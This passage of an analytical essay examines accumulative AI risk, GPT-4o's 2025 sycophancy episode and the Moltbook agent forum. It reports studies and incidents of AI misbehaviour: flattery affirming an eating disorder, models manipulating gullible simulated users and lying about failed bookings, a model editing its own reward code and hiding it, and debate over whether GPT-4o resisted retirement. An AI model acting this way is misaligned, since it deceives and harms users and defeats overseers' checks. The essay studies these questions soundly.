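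Experiments on feeds give some support to the first step and less to the second. The COVID-19 pandemic provides evidence on the third. In 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated that posts casting doubt on vaccines had lowered American Facebook users' intention to get vaccinated against the virus by about 2.3 percentage points. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false accounted for only 0.05 points, mainly because few people saw them. Many of the influential posts linked to accurate news stories, such as a report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after vaccination. Better detection of false claims would therefore not have prevented most of this effect.

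No evidence supports the last step. COVID-19 killed millions of people without bringing any country close to collapse. A virus that could end civilisation would have to be far deadlier, which would give people a much stronger reason to cooperate. Someone who skips a vaccine against a disease that kills fewer than one in 100 of the people it infects might well take one against a disease that kills half. So the effect of misinformation could shrink as the danger grew, a possibility the chain leaves out.

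In the other chain, governments come to see AI as a source of military and economic power, and each fears that a rival will get ahead. They stop cooperating, neglect safety and spend more on autonomous weapons. The tension makes war between nuclear powers more likely, and in such a war one side might launch a nuclear first strike. Smoke from burning cities could then block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world, and the resulting famine might, at worst, cause human extinction.

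The start of this chain is already visible. In October 2022, for example, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly on military grounds. But nuclear rivalry is decades older than modern AI, so the question is how much AI adds to it. Everyday technology contributes only at the start, when popular apps bring money and prestige to companies that governments see as national assets, and a picture trend brings very little of either.

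Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively judge that rivalry between states is especially important, because it affects five of the six sources of existential risk in their diagram. They admit that such comparisons are speculative at best.

### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh considers what happens when many such chains operate at once. She imagines the world in 2040 to show how the damage might build up until a final trigger causes a collapse.

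By then, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into homes through smart fridges and mirrors. Governments watch everyone, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and 0.1 per cent of the population controls more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer believe anything they hear can't agree on what to do. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

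Everyday technology plays a bigger role in this scenario than in most accounts of AI catastrophe, since assistants spread the propaganda and household gadgets give the attackers a way in. But a coordinated attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster even for healthy societies. The more damage the trigger could do by itself, the less of the catastrophe the accumulated harms explain. The scenario would be a better argument for accumulative risk if the trigger were something today's societies routinely survive, such as a recession or a bad flu season.

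Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. This is a fair point, but the same connections let scientists share the virus's genome within weeks and companies deliver vaccines within a year, so a connected world isn't obviously more fragile overall.

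Myanmar partly fits the accumulative pattern. Decades of discrimination and years of propaganda came before a small attack, which set off violence far out of proportion to it. But most of the accumulated harm came from the state's own laws and policies, and AI had little to do with it. The army was working as its commanders intended, and they had prepared before the attack, so the violence didn't result from institutions breaking down. Myanmar shows that years of smaller wrongs can make a planned atrocity easier to carry out, but it isn't an example of unplanned disruptions adding up to an unwanted collapse.

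### What if nobody needs people any more?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that needs no trigger. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems depend on human work, so whoever runs them has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, this dependence disappears, and people's deliberate influence weakens as they lose their income.

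Coffee is one of their examples. Consumers in rich countries can reliably buy it because they have money, which most of them earn by working. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If wages shrank towards nothing, companies would have less and less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

Nobody has to intend this. A firm that insists on human oversight loses customers to one that doesn't. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to listen to workers. Each change makes the others harder to reverse, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. In the milder version, people remain comfortable but lose control over where society is going, while in the severe one they can no longer afford land, energy or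 food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the severe version as a flowchart that runs from capable AI through widespread use and lost jobs to people who can't meet their basic needs.

The argument has a clear mechanism, and anyone can check some of its predictions against public statistics. It will look weaker if labour's share of income stays near 60 per cent while AI takes over more tasks. Its weakest step is the claim that people who lose their jobs will also lose power. Voters who saw their wages disappearing could tax AI companies heavily while they still had the votes, and many people already own shares through their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues discuss redistribution and ownership, but think people could still lose control over what the economy is for. The closest comparison is probably states that live on oil revenue.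 Many of them are autocracies, as the argument would predict, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

The Rohingya had almost no influence over the state, which treated them as disposable and had even taken away their right to vote before the 2015 election. Their case supports the premise that people without influence are in great danger. It provides no evidence that AI will take influence away from everyone else, since human politicians and generals had long since excluded the Rohingya.

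Picture trends play almost no part in this story, which depends on whether AI replaces workers and decision-makers. An accounting program that no one posts about could matter more than a filter that a hundred million people try.

### From feeds to conversations

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make a more modest claim in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They worry that safety researchers concentrate on vivid disasters and single bad answers, and so overlook harm that builds up through repeated use, which they call "trajectory neglect". For example, someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted may get a kind and reasonable answer every time, but after 50 such answers may find it much harder to see the other side.

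Social media is useful to them as a guide to what researchers should look for, and they say plainly that it isn't proof that chatbots have the same effects. Both kinds of system observe people, draw conclusions about them, adapt to them and then observe how they respond. They suggest four reasons why a chatbot might do this more effectively than a feed:

- it can write a new answer for each user;
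- users tell it in words what they want, fear and object to;
- it may remember earlier conversations;
- the same chatbot may advise someone on work, shopping and marriage.

These are hypotheses, and one of the studies discussed with them shows how hard they are to test. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot for four weeks and found no significant effect of the assignment on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that the chatbot caused them, because loneliness can also lead people to use a chatbot more.

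Myanmar is a poor example of trajectory neglect. Many of the posts against the Rohingya were openly hateful, and people in Myanmar repeatedly told Facebook about them. The company would have done much better just by deleting posts that broke its existing rules. Li and colleagues are concerned with harm that would remain even if a company enforced its rules perfectly.

They argue that gradual harms deserve sustained attention alongside existential threats, but don't claim that the two are equally severe. Their paper doesn't explain how narrower views or less privacy among millions of people would cause a society to collapse, so anyone who cites it as evidence for that has to supply the explanation.

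### Would people just let it happen?

In August 2026, the philosopher Petr Jedlička published a detailed critique of gradual scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group let harms reinforce one another but include nothing that would slow them down. People in these scenarios lose their jobs, privacy and influence and largely put up with it, which he thinks history makes implausible.

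He thinks four things are missing. People interpret what is happening to them and act on that interpretation, even if it's wrong. They also organise. Countries have different institutions, so what happens in the United States need not happen in Europe or China. And people often push back when they feel that something is taking away their freedom. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI.

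Jedlička even thinks the resistance could begin before the technology exists. If enough people believe that superhuman AI is coming, they may force governments to restrict it, which would keep the prediction from coming true. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

His criticism is mostly right, but he overstates it. In the diagram that contrasts sudden and gradual catastrophe, Kasirzadeh draws the gradual path as a zigzag, with dips that stand for local recoveries. She also mentions citizens who resist surveillance, though in her account their resistance only prompts governments to watch them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that the economic, political and cultural pressures would reinforce one another. So both accounts include resistance, but neither gives a reason to think it would nearly always fail.

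Such correction sometimes fails. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers, and the mills kept their machines. Jedlička warns of survivorship bias, since only societies that corrected their mistakes are still here to write about them. He also accepts that a gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before anyone revolted. The correction he has in mind may include riots, revolutions or wars, which could themselves be catastrophes.

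Facebook acted too late in Myanmar. Local groups had warned the company for years, but when it hired reviewers and removed the generals' accounts in 2018, nearly 725,000 people had already fled. Such measures may well prevent a later atrocity, but we can't assume that a society or company will change course in time just because it eventually does.

### Making the claim testable

The idea that everyday harms add up is hard to disprove, and none of these writers fully resolves that problem. If every harm from AI weakens society a little, then each new scandal supports the hypothesis, but a quiet year doesn't count against it because collapse may still come. Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie and acknowledges that nobody has yet validated models of how the harms interact. Without a threshold, we can't tell how close a society that has suffered many small harms is to collapse.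 Jedlička's critique has a similar problem because he doesn't specify when resistance would succeed.

The claim becomes testable if someone says in advance what should get worse, by how much and when. For example, a researcher could predict that people in regions with more AI-made misinformation will evacuate more slowly before the next hurricane, after allowing for differences in wealth and earlier trust in government. If they evacuate just as quickly, the link between misinformation and slower evacuation is weaker than the researcher thought. A few results like this would show whether societies are becoming less able to cope, though not whether civilisation could collapse.

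The claim about Facebook's algorithm in Myanmar is easier to test, at least in principle. If Meta still has the records, they could show how many people saw the army's posts because they followed its pages and how many because Facebook recommended the posts. Amnesty's case would be far stronger if most readers came through recommendations. If nearly all of them were followers, the algorithm can have contributed little beyond helping those pages find followers. To find out whether the posts led to more violence, an independent researcher would still need to compare places where more and fewer people saw them, as Yanagizawa-Drott did with radio in Rwanda.

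## GPT-4o: a chatbot trained on its users' approval

Unlike a feed, a chatbot writes its own answers. If its maker trains it on users' ratings, those ratings can change what it tells everyone, including people who never rate anything.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon found that it praised almost anything they typed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger pangs. ChatGPT answered, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

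Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two post-mortems.

### What the thumbs changed

The second post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains a model that has already learned to predict text. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals might measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

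An example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Someone asks whether to put their savings into a bad business idea, and the model writes a candid answer and a flattering one.

| | Quality score | Approval score | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

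Once approval counts for more than a third of the total score, training strengthens the flattering answer in every conversation with scores like these, even though neither answer has changed and nobody has decided that flattery is good.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't publish an experiment that separated the changes, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

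### Why the tests didn't stop it

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The new version did well on automated tests of skills and behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The company's safety tests concentrated on harm that malicious users might do, rather than on users who wanted praise. A small number of real users tried the new version and seemed to like it.

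Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impression, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

The trial with real users was a particularly weak safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had just been trained to improve. Flattering users would therefore help the model pass.

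The update's release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI hadn't announced it because it expected the changes to be subtle. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when users' ratings looked good.

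### An experiment with gullible users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) described a worse version of the same problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on the ratings of simulated users. Carroll had also led the simulation in which a feed increased engagement by changing users' tastes.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. It held conversations with users played by other language models, which approved or disapproved of its answers. The researchers trained it on those ratings, let it talk to more users and repeated the process. They set up four kinds of conversation:

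- a user talks about a temptation, such as taking drugs, as if to a therapist;
- a user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this;
- a user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time;
- a user asks about politics and reveals an opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of whatever a user was considering and agreed with extreme political opinions.

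At first every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore made most users in the therapy conversations sensible people who rewarded good advice. The rest rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were in this second group, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else.

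An example with invented numbers shows why training can favour a model that gives harmful advice only to gullible users. Suppose sensible users approve of honest advice 80 per cent of the time and harmful advice 10 per cent of the time, while gullible users approve of honest advice 20 per cent of the time and harmful advice 90 per cent of the time. If 2 per cent of users are gullible, a model that is honest with everyone gets a thumbs-up in 78.8 per cent of conversations, and one that gives everyone harmful advice gets 11.6 per cent. A model that is honest with sensible users and gives harmful advice to gullible ones gets 80.2 per cent, so training favours it. A company watching only the average would see approval rise by 1.4 points and might well conclude that the update was a small improvement.

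The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix in conventional safety data, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the training material in one test. In the therapy conversations, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on public tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The second was to have another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

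Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the changes too. When 2 per cent of users were gullible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

The experiment shows that this sort of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it can't show how often that happens in a real product. The experiment's users were language models following instructions, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of their scenarios were unrealistic. Two per cent of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 would have been 10 million people, but nobody has measured what share of real users would reward a chatbot for harming them.

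### What happens with real ratings

Meta has tried training on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to an answer. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart, so a small number of enthusiastic reactions helped shape the answers that everyone received.

The researchers gave hearts different weights in training and tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users. The version with the highest weight received 28 per cent more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. With a lower weight, hearts rose by about 10 per cent and helpfulness fell by 4 per cent. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

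People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model also learned to say goodbye more often. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent, and in some conversations the model said it in reply to every message. It asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

This is reassuring in one respect, because a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye isn't acting to prolong the conversation. Training for time spent rather than approval might produce very different faults. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people who had formed delusions while using chatbots. After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities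 or claimed to be sentient. This is only a correlation, and people who are already absorbed may invite such messages. But if those messages do prolong conversations, a company that rewarded length could end up training its chatbot to express romantic interest in users.

Users' ratings also miss some kinds of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. (Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic when the paper came out.) Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. This most often happened when Claude confirmed something the user already believed, such as that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them.

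In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got more thumbs-ups than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were below average when users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and regretted it. A company can learn from thumbs-downs about harm that users notice, but someone who now believes in a conspiracy against them may be grateful for the help and give it a thumbs-up.

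Users' preferences don't always carry over into the finished model. Anthropic also has a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. Sharma and colleagues found that it neither clearly rewarded nor clearly discouraged bad answers to prompts designed to invite harmful dependence.

### Are users really to blame?

Two studies from late 2026 cast doubt on the popular explanation that chatbots flatter people because people reward flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy came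 from the text the models had learned to predict and the example answers they had learned to imitate.

That doesn't contradict OpenAI's explanation of the April update. The three models learned mostly from preferences supplied by other AI systems, while GPT-4o received a new signal from live users. OpenAI was also explaining why one version was worse than the last, not where sycophancy first came from. The company had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made an existing fault worse.

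The other study, Meta's *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), examined three large collections of human judgements in which people chose between two answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, but the margin was only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and agreement was often appropriate because the user was right.

The preference for agreeable answers depended heavily on who was judging. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship, visitors to a public website that compares chatbots favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Annotators recruited from five countries for a study of differing values favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Quick reactions to a chatbot, such as a thumbs-up, may therefore be worse training data than careful judgments of its answers.

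Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a model can become more sycophantic without further training. Putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. OpenAI had also noticed that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Dropping the thumbs signal would therefore remove only one of several causes of sycophancy.

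### More than a million people a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), in a given week:

- around 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania;
- around 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent;
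- around 0.15 per cent showed signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so the figure for suicidal planning comes to about 1.2 million people:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

These groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The signs are also so rare that small errors could distort the estimates. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users without these signs, it would raise about 800,000 false alarms a week. The software also misses some people who are in danger.

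Above all, the estimate doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. In 2022, about 3.8 million American adults made a suicide plan, before almost any of them had used a chatbot. Any service with 800 million users will have many suicidal users, and some may find it easier to confide in a chatbot than in a person. To learn whether ChatGPT helps or harms them, researchers would have to compare similar people who received different kinds of answers.

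If a model responded badly to one in 100 of those 1.2 million people, that would be 12,000 people a week. Mental health experts judged that OpenAI's updated GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult test conversations, though any two experts agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it can't have played any part. OpenAI reversed that update within days, returning everyone to an earlier version of GPT-4o, probably much like the one he had used. The reversal didn't fix whatever had been wrong with the model before.

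### The states go to court

US states began by suing a smaller company, Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters. Kentucky sued it in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that other states would adapt Kentucky's arguments.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The state's attorney general said Florida was the first state to do so (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). According to the trade publication PPC Land, the complaint describes sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o and quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement against the company. The privacy group EPIC says Florida wants the court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance and to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the chatbot as safe.

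The post-mortems were unusually frank, and it would be a pity if companies responded to lawsuits by publishing less. But an admission is of little use if nobody can hold the company to it.

On 12 June, a coalition of 42 attorneys general demanded records from OpenAI about sycophancy, how it keeps users engaged and how it treats children (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*).

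Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it for longer, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that British Columbia had sued the month before and that the company faces dozens of private suits. OpenAI points to its parental controls, its reminders to take breaks and the version for teenagers it introduced in August 2026.

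The October suits also concern AI systems that escape control. The states accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked other companies, and Idaho's complaint mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states argue that OpenAI put profit before safety in both cases. Even if they are right, the same carelessness could produce a chatbot that flatters a teenager and a model that breaks into a computer without either making the other more likely.

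The suits might still lower the risk of catastrophe. Some ask courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless its makers can show that it shares human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If a court agreed, complaints about an everyday chatbot would lead to limits on frontier models.

### The campaign to bring it back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's list of models. Many users were furious. Some found the new model cold, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day Altman promised that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

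Six months later OpenAI removed GPT-4o again. The lawyer's newsletter *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* says the company retired several versions in February 2026 because of sycophancy. OpenAI's notice that January instead cited low use, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because only paying users could choose it. If about 5 per cent of users were paying, roughly one in 50 of them still chose GPT-4o each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

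Some people saw the August campaign as a warning about AI that resists being switched off, because the model had made users so fond of it that they fought to keep it available, and OpenAI gave in.

A more ordinary explanation fits the same facts. People often object when a company takes away something they like, and OpenAI had given users no warning. Such complaints can bring back a product that isn't trying to save itself. In April 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its main drink with a new recipe, and after many customers complained, it brought the old one back within three months.

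The campaign is evidence of what users wanted, but it is almost no evidence about whether GPT-4o had any goal of its own. Unlike a soft drink, a chatbot can talk to its supporters, and GPT-4o could have urged them to protest or helped them write petitions. But helping a user who asks for a petition is ordinary obedience, and most of the conversations that created the attachment took place before anyone knew that OpenAI would remove the model.

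The campaign also matters because a company may find it harder to withdraw a flawed model that many customers love, whether or not the model has goals of its own. Training on approval makes this more likely because it favours whatever people become fond of. In August 2025, pressure from customers kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. Such pressure would be much more serious if the flaw were dangerous to everyone and the company depended on the customers who loved the model.

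### Could flattery turn into deception?

The case for a link to catastrophe starts from the training method. Training a model to win approval rewards it for telling the truth only when raters like the truth or can check it. The booking experiment shows this on a small scale, since the model lied when the user couldn't see that the tool had failed. A more capable model might learn to deceive its safety testers, because they also give or withhold approval. If it hid a dangerous fault well enough, its developers might put it in charge of something important.

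Some evidence suggests that a model that learns flattery and related cheating can go on to more serious tampering. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, beginning with political flattery. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the program that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or only about one in 700, and in seven of those 45 it also altered a test to hide what it had done. A version without this training never edited the program in 100,000 attempts. The researchers had designed the tasks to encourage the tampering.

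Sycophancy could also contribute to a catastrophe without any deception. A president who asks an AI adviser whether an attack will succeed needs to hear how it could fail. Human advisers flatter leaders too, so the added risk depends on whether the AI is more or less frank than the person it replaces. There is no known case of a chatbot's flattery starting a war.

However, OpenAI noticed the fault within three days and reversed the update in about five. Users could see the flattery and complained loudly. The model did not interfere with the rollback, which required no new scientific discovery. If training on approval usually leads to failures like this one, companies can correct them long before anything like a catastrophe.

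I would put less weight on that speed than it first seems to deserve.

The April update flattered almost everybody, so the problem was easy to spot. The model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues misbehaved with only 2 per cent of users and passed the standard tests, so complaints would have been much rarer, and some of the people it harmed would have been pleased with it. The rollback was also possible because GPT-4o ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, whereas a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

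### How to tell a bug from a warning

The April update may have been an ordinary product fault or an early sign of a problem that gets worse as models improve. Researchers could run experiments to distinguish between the two explanations.

Researchers could train increasingly capable models on the same ratings, with the same small share of gullible users, and ask independent testers to look for manipulation. If testers found less of it in the stronger models while the harm to gullible users stayed the same or grew, that would support the more worrying explanation. If testers found it just as easily, or if stronger models manipulated people less, the April update would look more like a bug. Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour in models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller than today's frontier models.

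Researchers could also test whether training a model on users' approval makes it more willing to lie to its developers about work that no user will rate. An increase would show that the dishonesty had spread beyond pleasing users. Without one, a main step on the route from flattery to loss of control would be missing.

Self-preservation needs a different test. A researcher could tell GPT-4o in some conversations that OpenAI was about to retire it, and in others that a rival company was about to retire a similar chatbot, with the simulated users equally upset in both cases. If GPT-4o encouraged protests equally often, it would probably just be agreeing with unhappy people. If it encouraged them much more often on its own behalf, and also raised the subject unprompted, the idea that it sought to survive would be worth taking seriously. Comparing versions trained with and without the thumbs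 signal would then show whether users' approval contributed to the behavior.

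## OpenClaw and Moltbook: a craze for personal AI agents

An AI agent takes actions as well as answering questions. GPT-4o could encourage a user to send a foolish email, but the user still had to send it, whereas an agent can send it itself. In January 2026, an agent called OpenClaw became popular with people who like trying new software. Within days, a forum for such agents had led some onlookers to believe that machines were plotting against humanity.

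Peter Steinberger, a software developer, created OpenClaw and let anyone download it. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can open files and use messaging apps such as Discord and Signal, as Huamani explains in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (2026). Users can also give it their passwords and access to their online accounts. Steinberger first called it Clawdbot, but Anthropic thought the name was too close to Claude, so he briefly renamed it Moltbot before settling on OpenClaw.

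Late that month the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook. He wanted his own agent to do more than answer his email, so he and the agent built a forum where agents could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind". It looks much like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. An owner tells an agent to join and usually gives it a few personality traits. The software then wakes the agent every few hours to read the forum and perhaps post. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, according to Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026).

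### A religion, some manifestos and a "singularity"

Some agents posted about whether they were conscious. Others announced Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans and moulting, with five tenets and a scripture called the Book of Molt. There were also manifestos calling humanity obsolete. People shared screenshots in which agents seemed to be arranging to talk where no human could read their messages.

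Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", the supposed point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, where "takeoff" means a rapid rise in AI's abilities. After experimenting with agents himself, he called it "a dumpster fire" and advised people not to run such software on their computers, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*. He had tried it only on an isolated system, and said "even then I was scared". He was now warning people about their private data, a very different fear from the one his first remark had encouraged.

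The screenshots were not representative of the forum. Li found hostility to humans in 0.43 per cent of posts from the first few days. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) used software to identify the main emotion in each of about 230,000 posts, and it was anger in just 63. Most posts were neutral, and curiosity was the most common emotion among the rest. Many posts promoted cryptocurrencies.

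### Seventeen thousand people and a million fake accounts

Researchers at the security company Wiz browsed Moltbook like ordinary visitors and within minutes had access to its entire database, according to the company's *Hacking Moltbook*. Nobody had switched on the setting that restricts who can access the data. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of Moltbook's code.

The database listed about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook advertised, an average of 88 agents per owner. One person could register any number of agents, and people could also post as agents themselves.

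That average probably overstates how many agents a typical owner had. Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, told Huamani that he had instructed his agent to register a million accounts. If those accounts were among the 1.5 million, the other owners averaged about 30 agents each.

Harlan Stewart examined the three most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He traced two to people who were marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that didn't exist, 9to5Mac reported. Stewart works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, so he had no obvious motive to play the story down. *MIT Technology Review* later found that a human had written the post Karpathy shared, according to Business Today (2026).

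Agents wrote many of the posts, but usually on their owners' instructions. *MIT Technology Review* called this "more puppetry than autonomy" (quoted in Schneier on Security, *On Moltbook*, 2026).

### Telling people from agents by their timing

Stewart could check only a few posts by hand. Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to classify thousands of accounts by when they posted. Moltbook instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits, so an agent left to itself should post fairly regularly. A person can tell an agent to post at any time, which makes the gaps between posts uneven.

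Li measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap. Dividing by the mean makes an account that posts every four hours comparable with one that posts once a day.

Here are two invented accounts, each with six posts and therefore five gaps:

| | Gaps between posts (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
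|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular account | 4, 5, 3, 5, 3 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Irregular account | 1, 1, 16, 1, 1 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |

For the irregular account, four gaps differ from the mean by 3 hours and one differs by 12. The squares of these differences add up to 180:

180 ÷ 5 = 36, and √36 = 6

6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

Both accounts post every four hours on average, so counting posts would not distinguish them.

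Li treated a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced, and 29.9 per cent fell in between.

Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six popular themes and found that none was clearly autonomous. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular accounts. The first anti-human post came from an account with a coefficient of 0.88, in the middle range. Li couldn't classify the first account for the other two themes, secret languages and the phrase "my human". The phrase probably comes from Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped "your human" with.

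### How far to trust the timing

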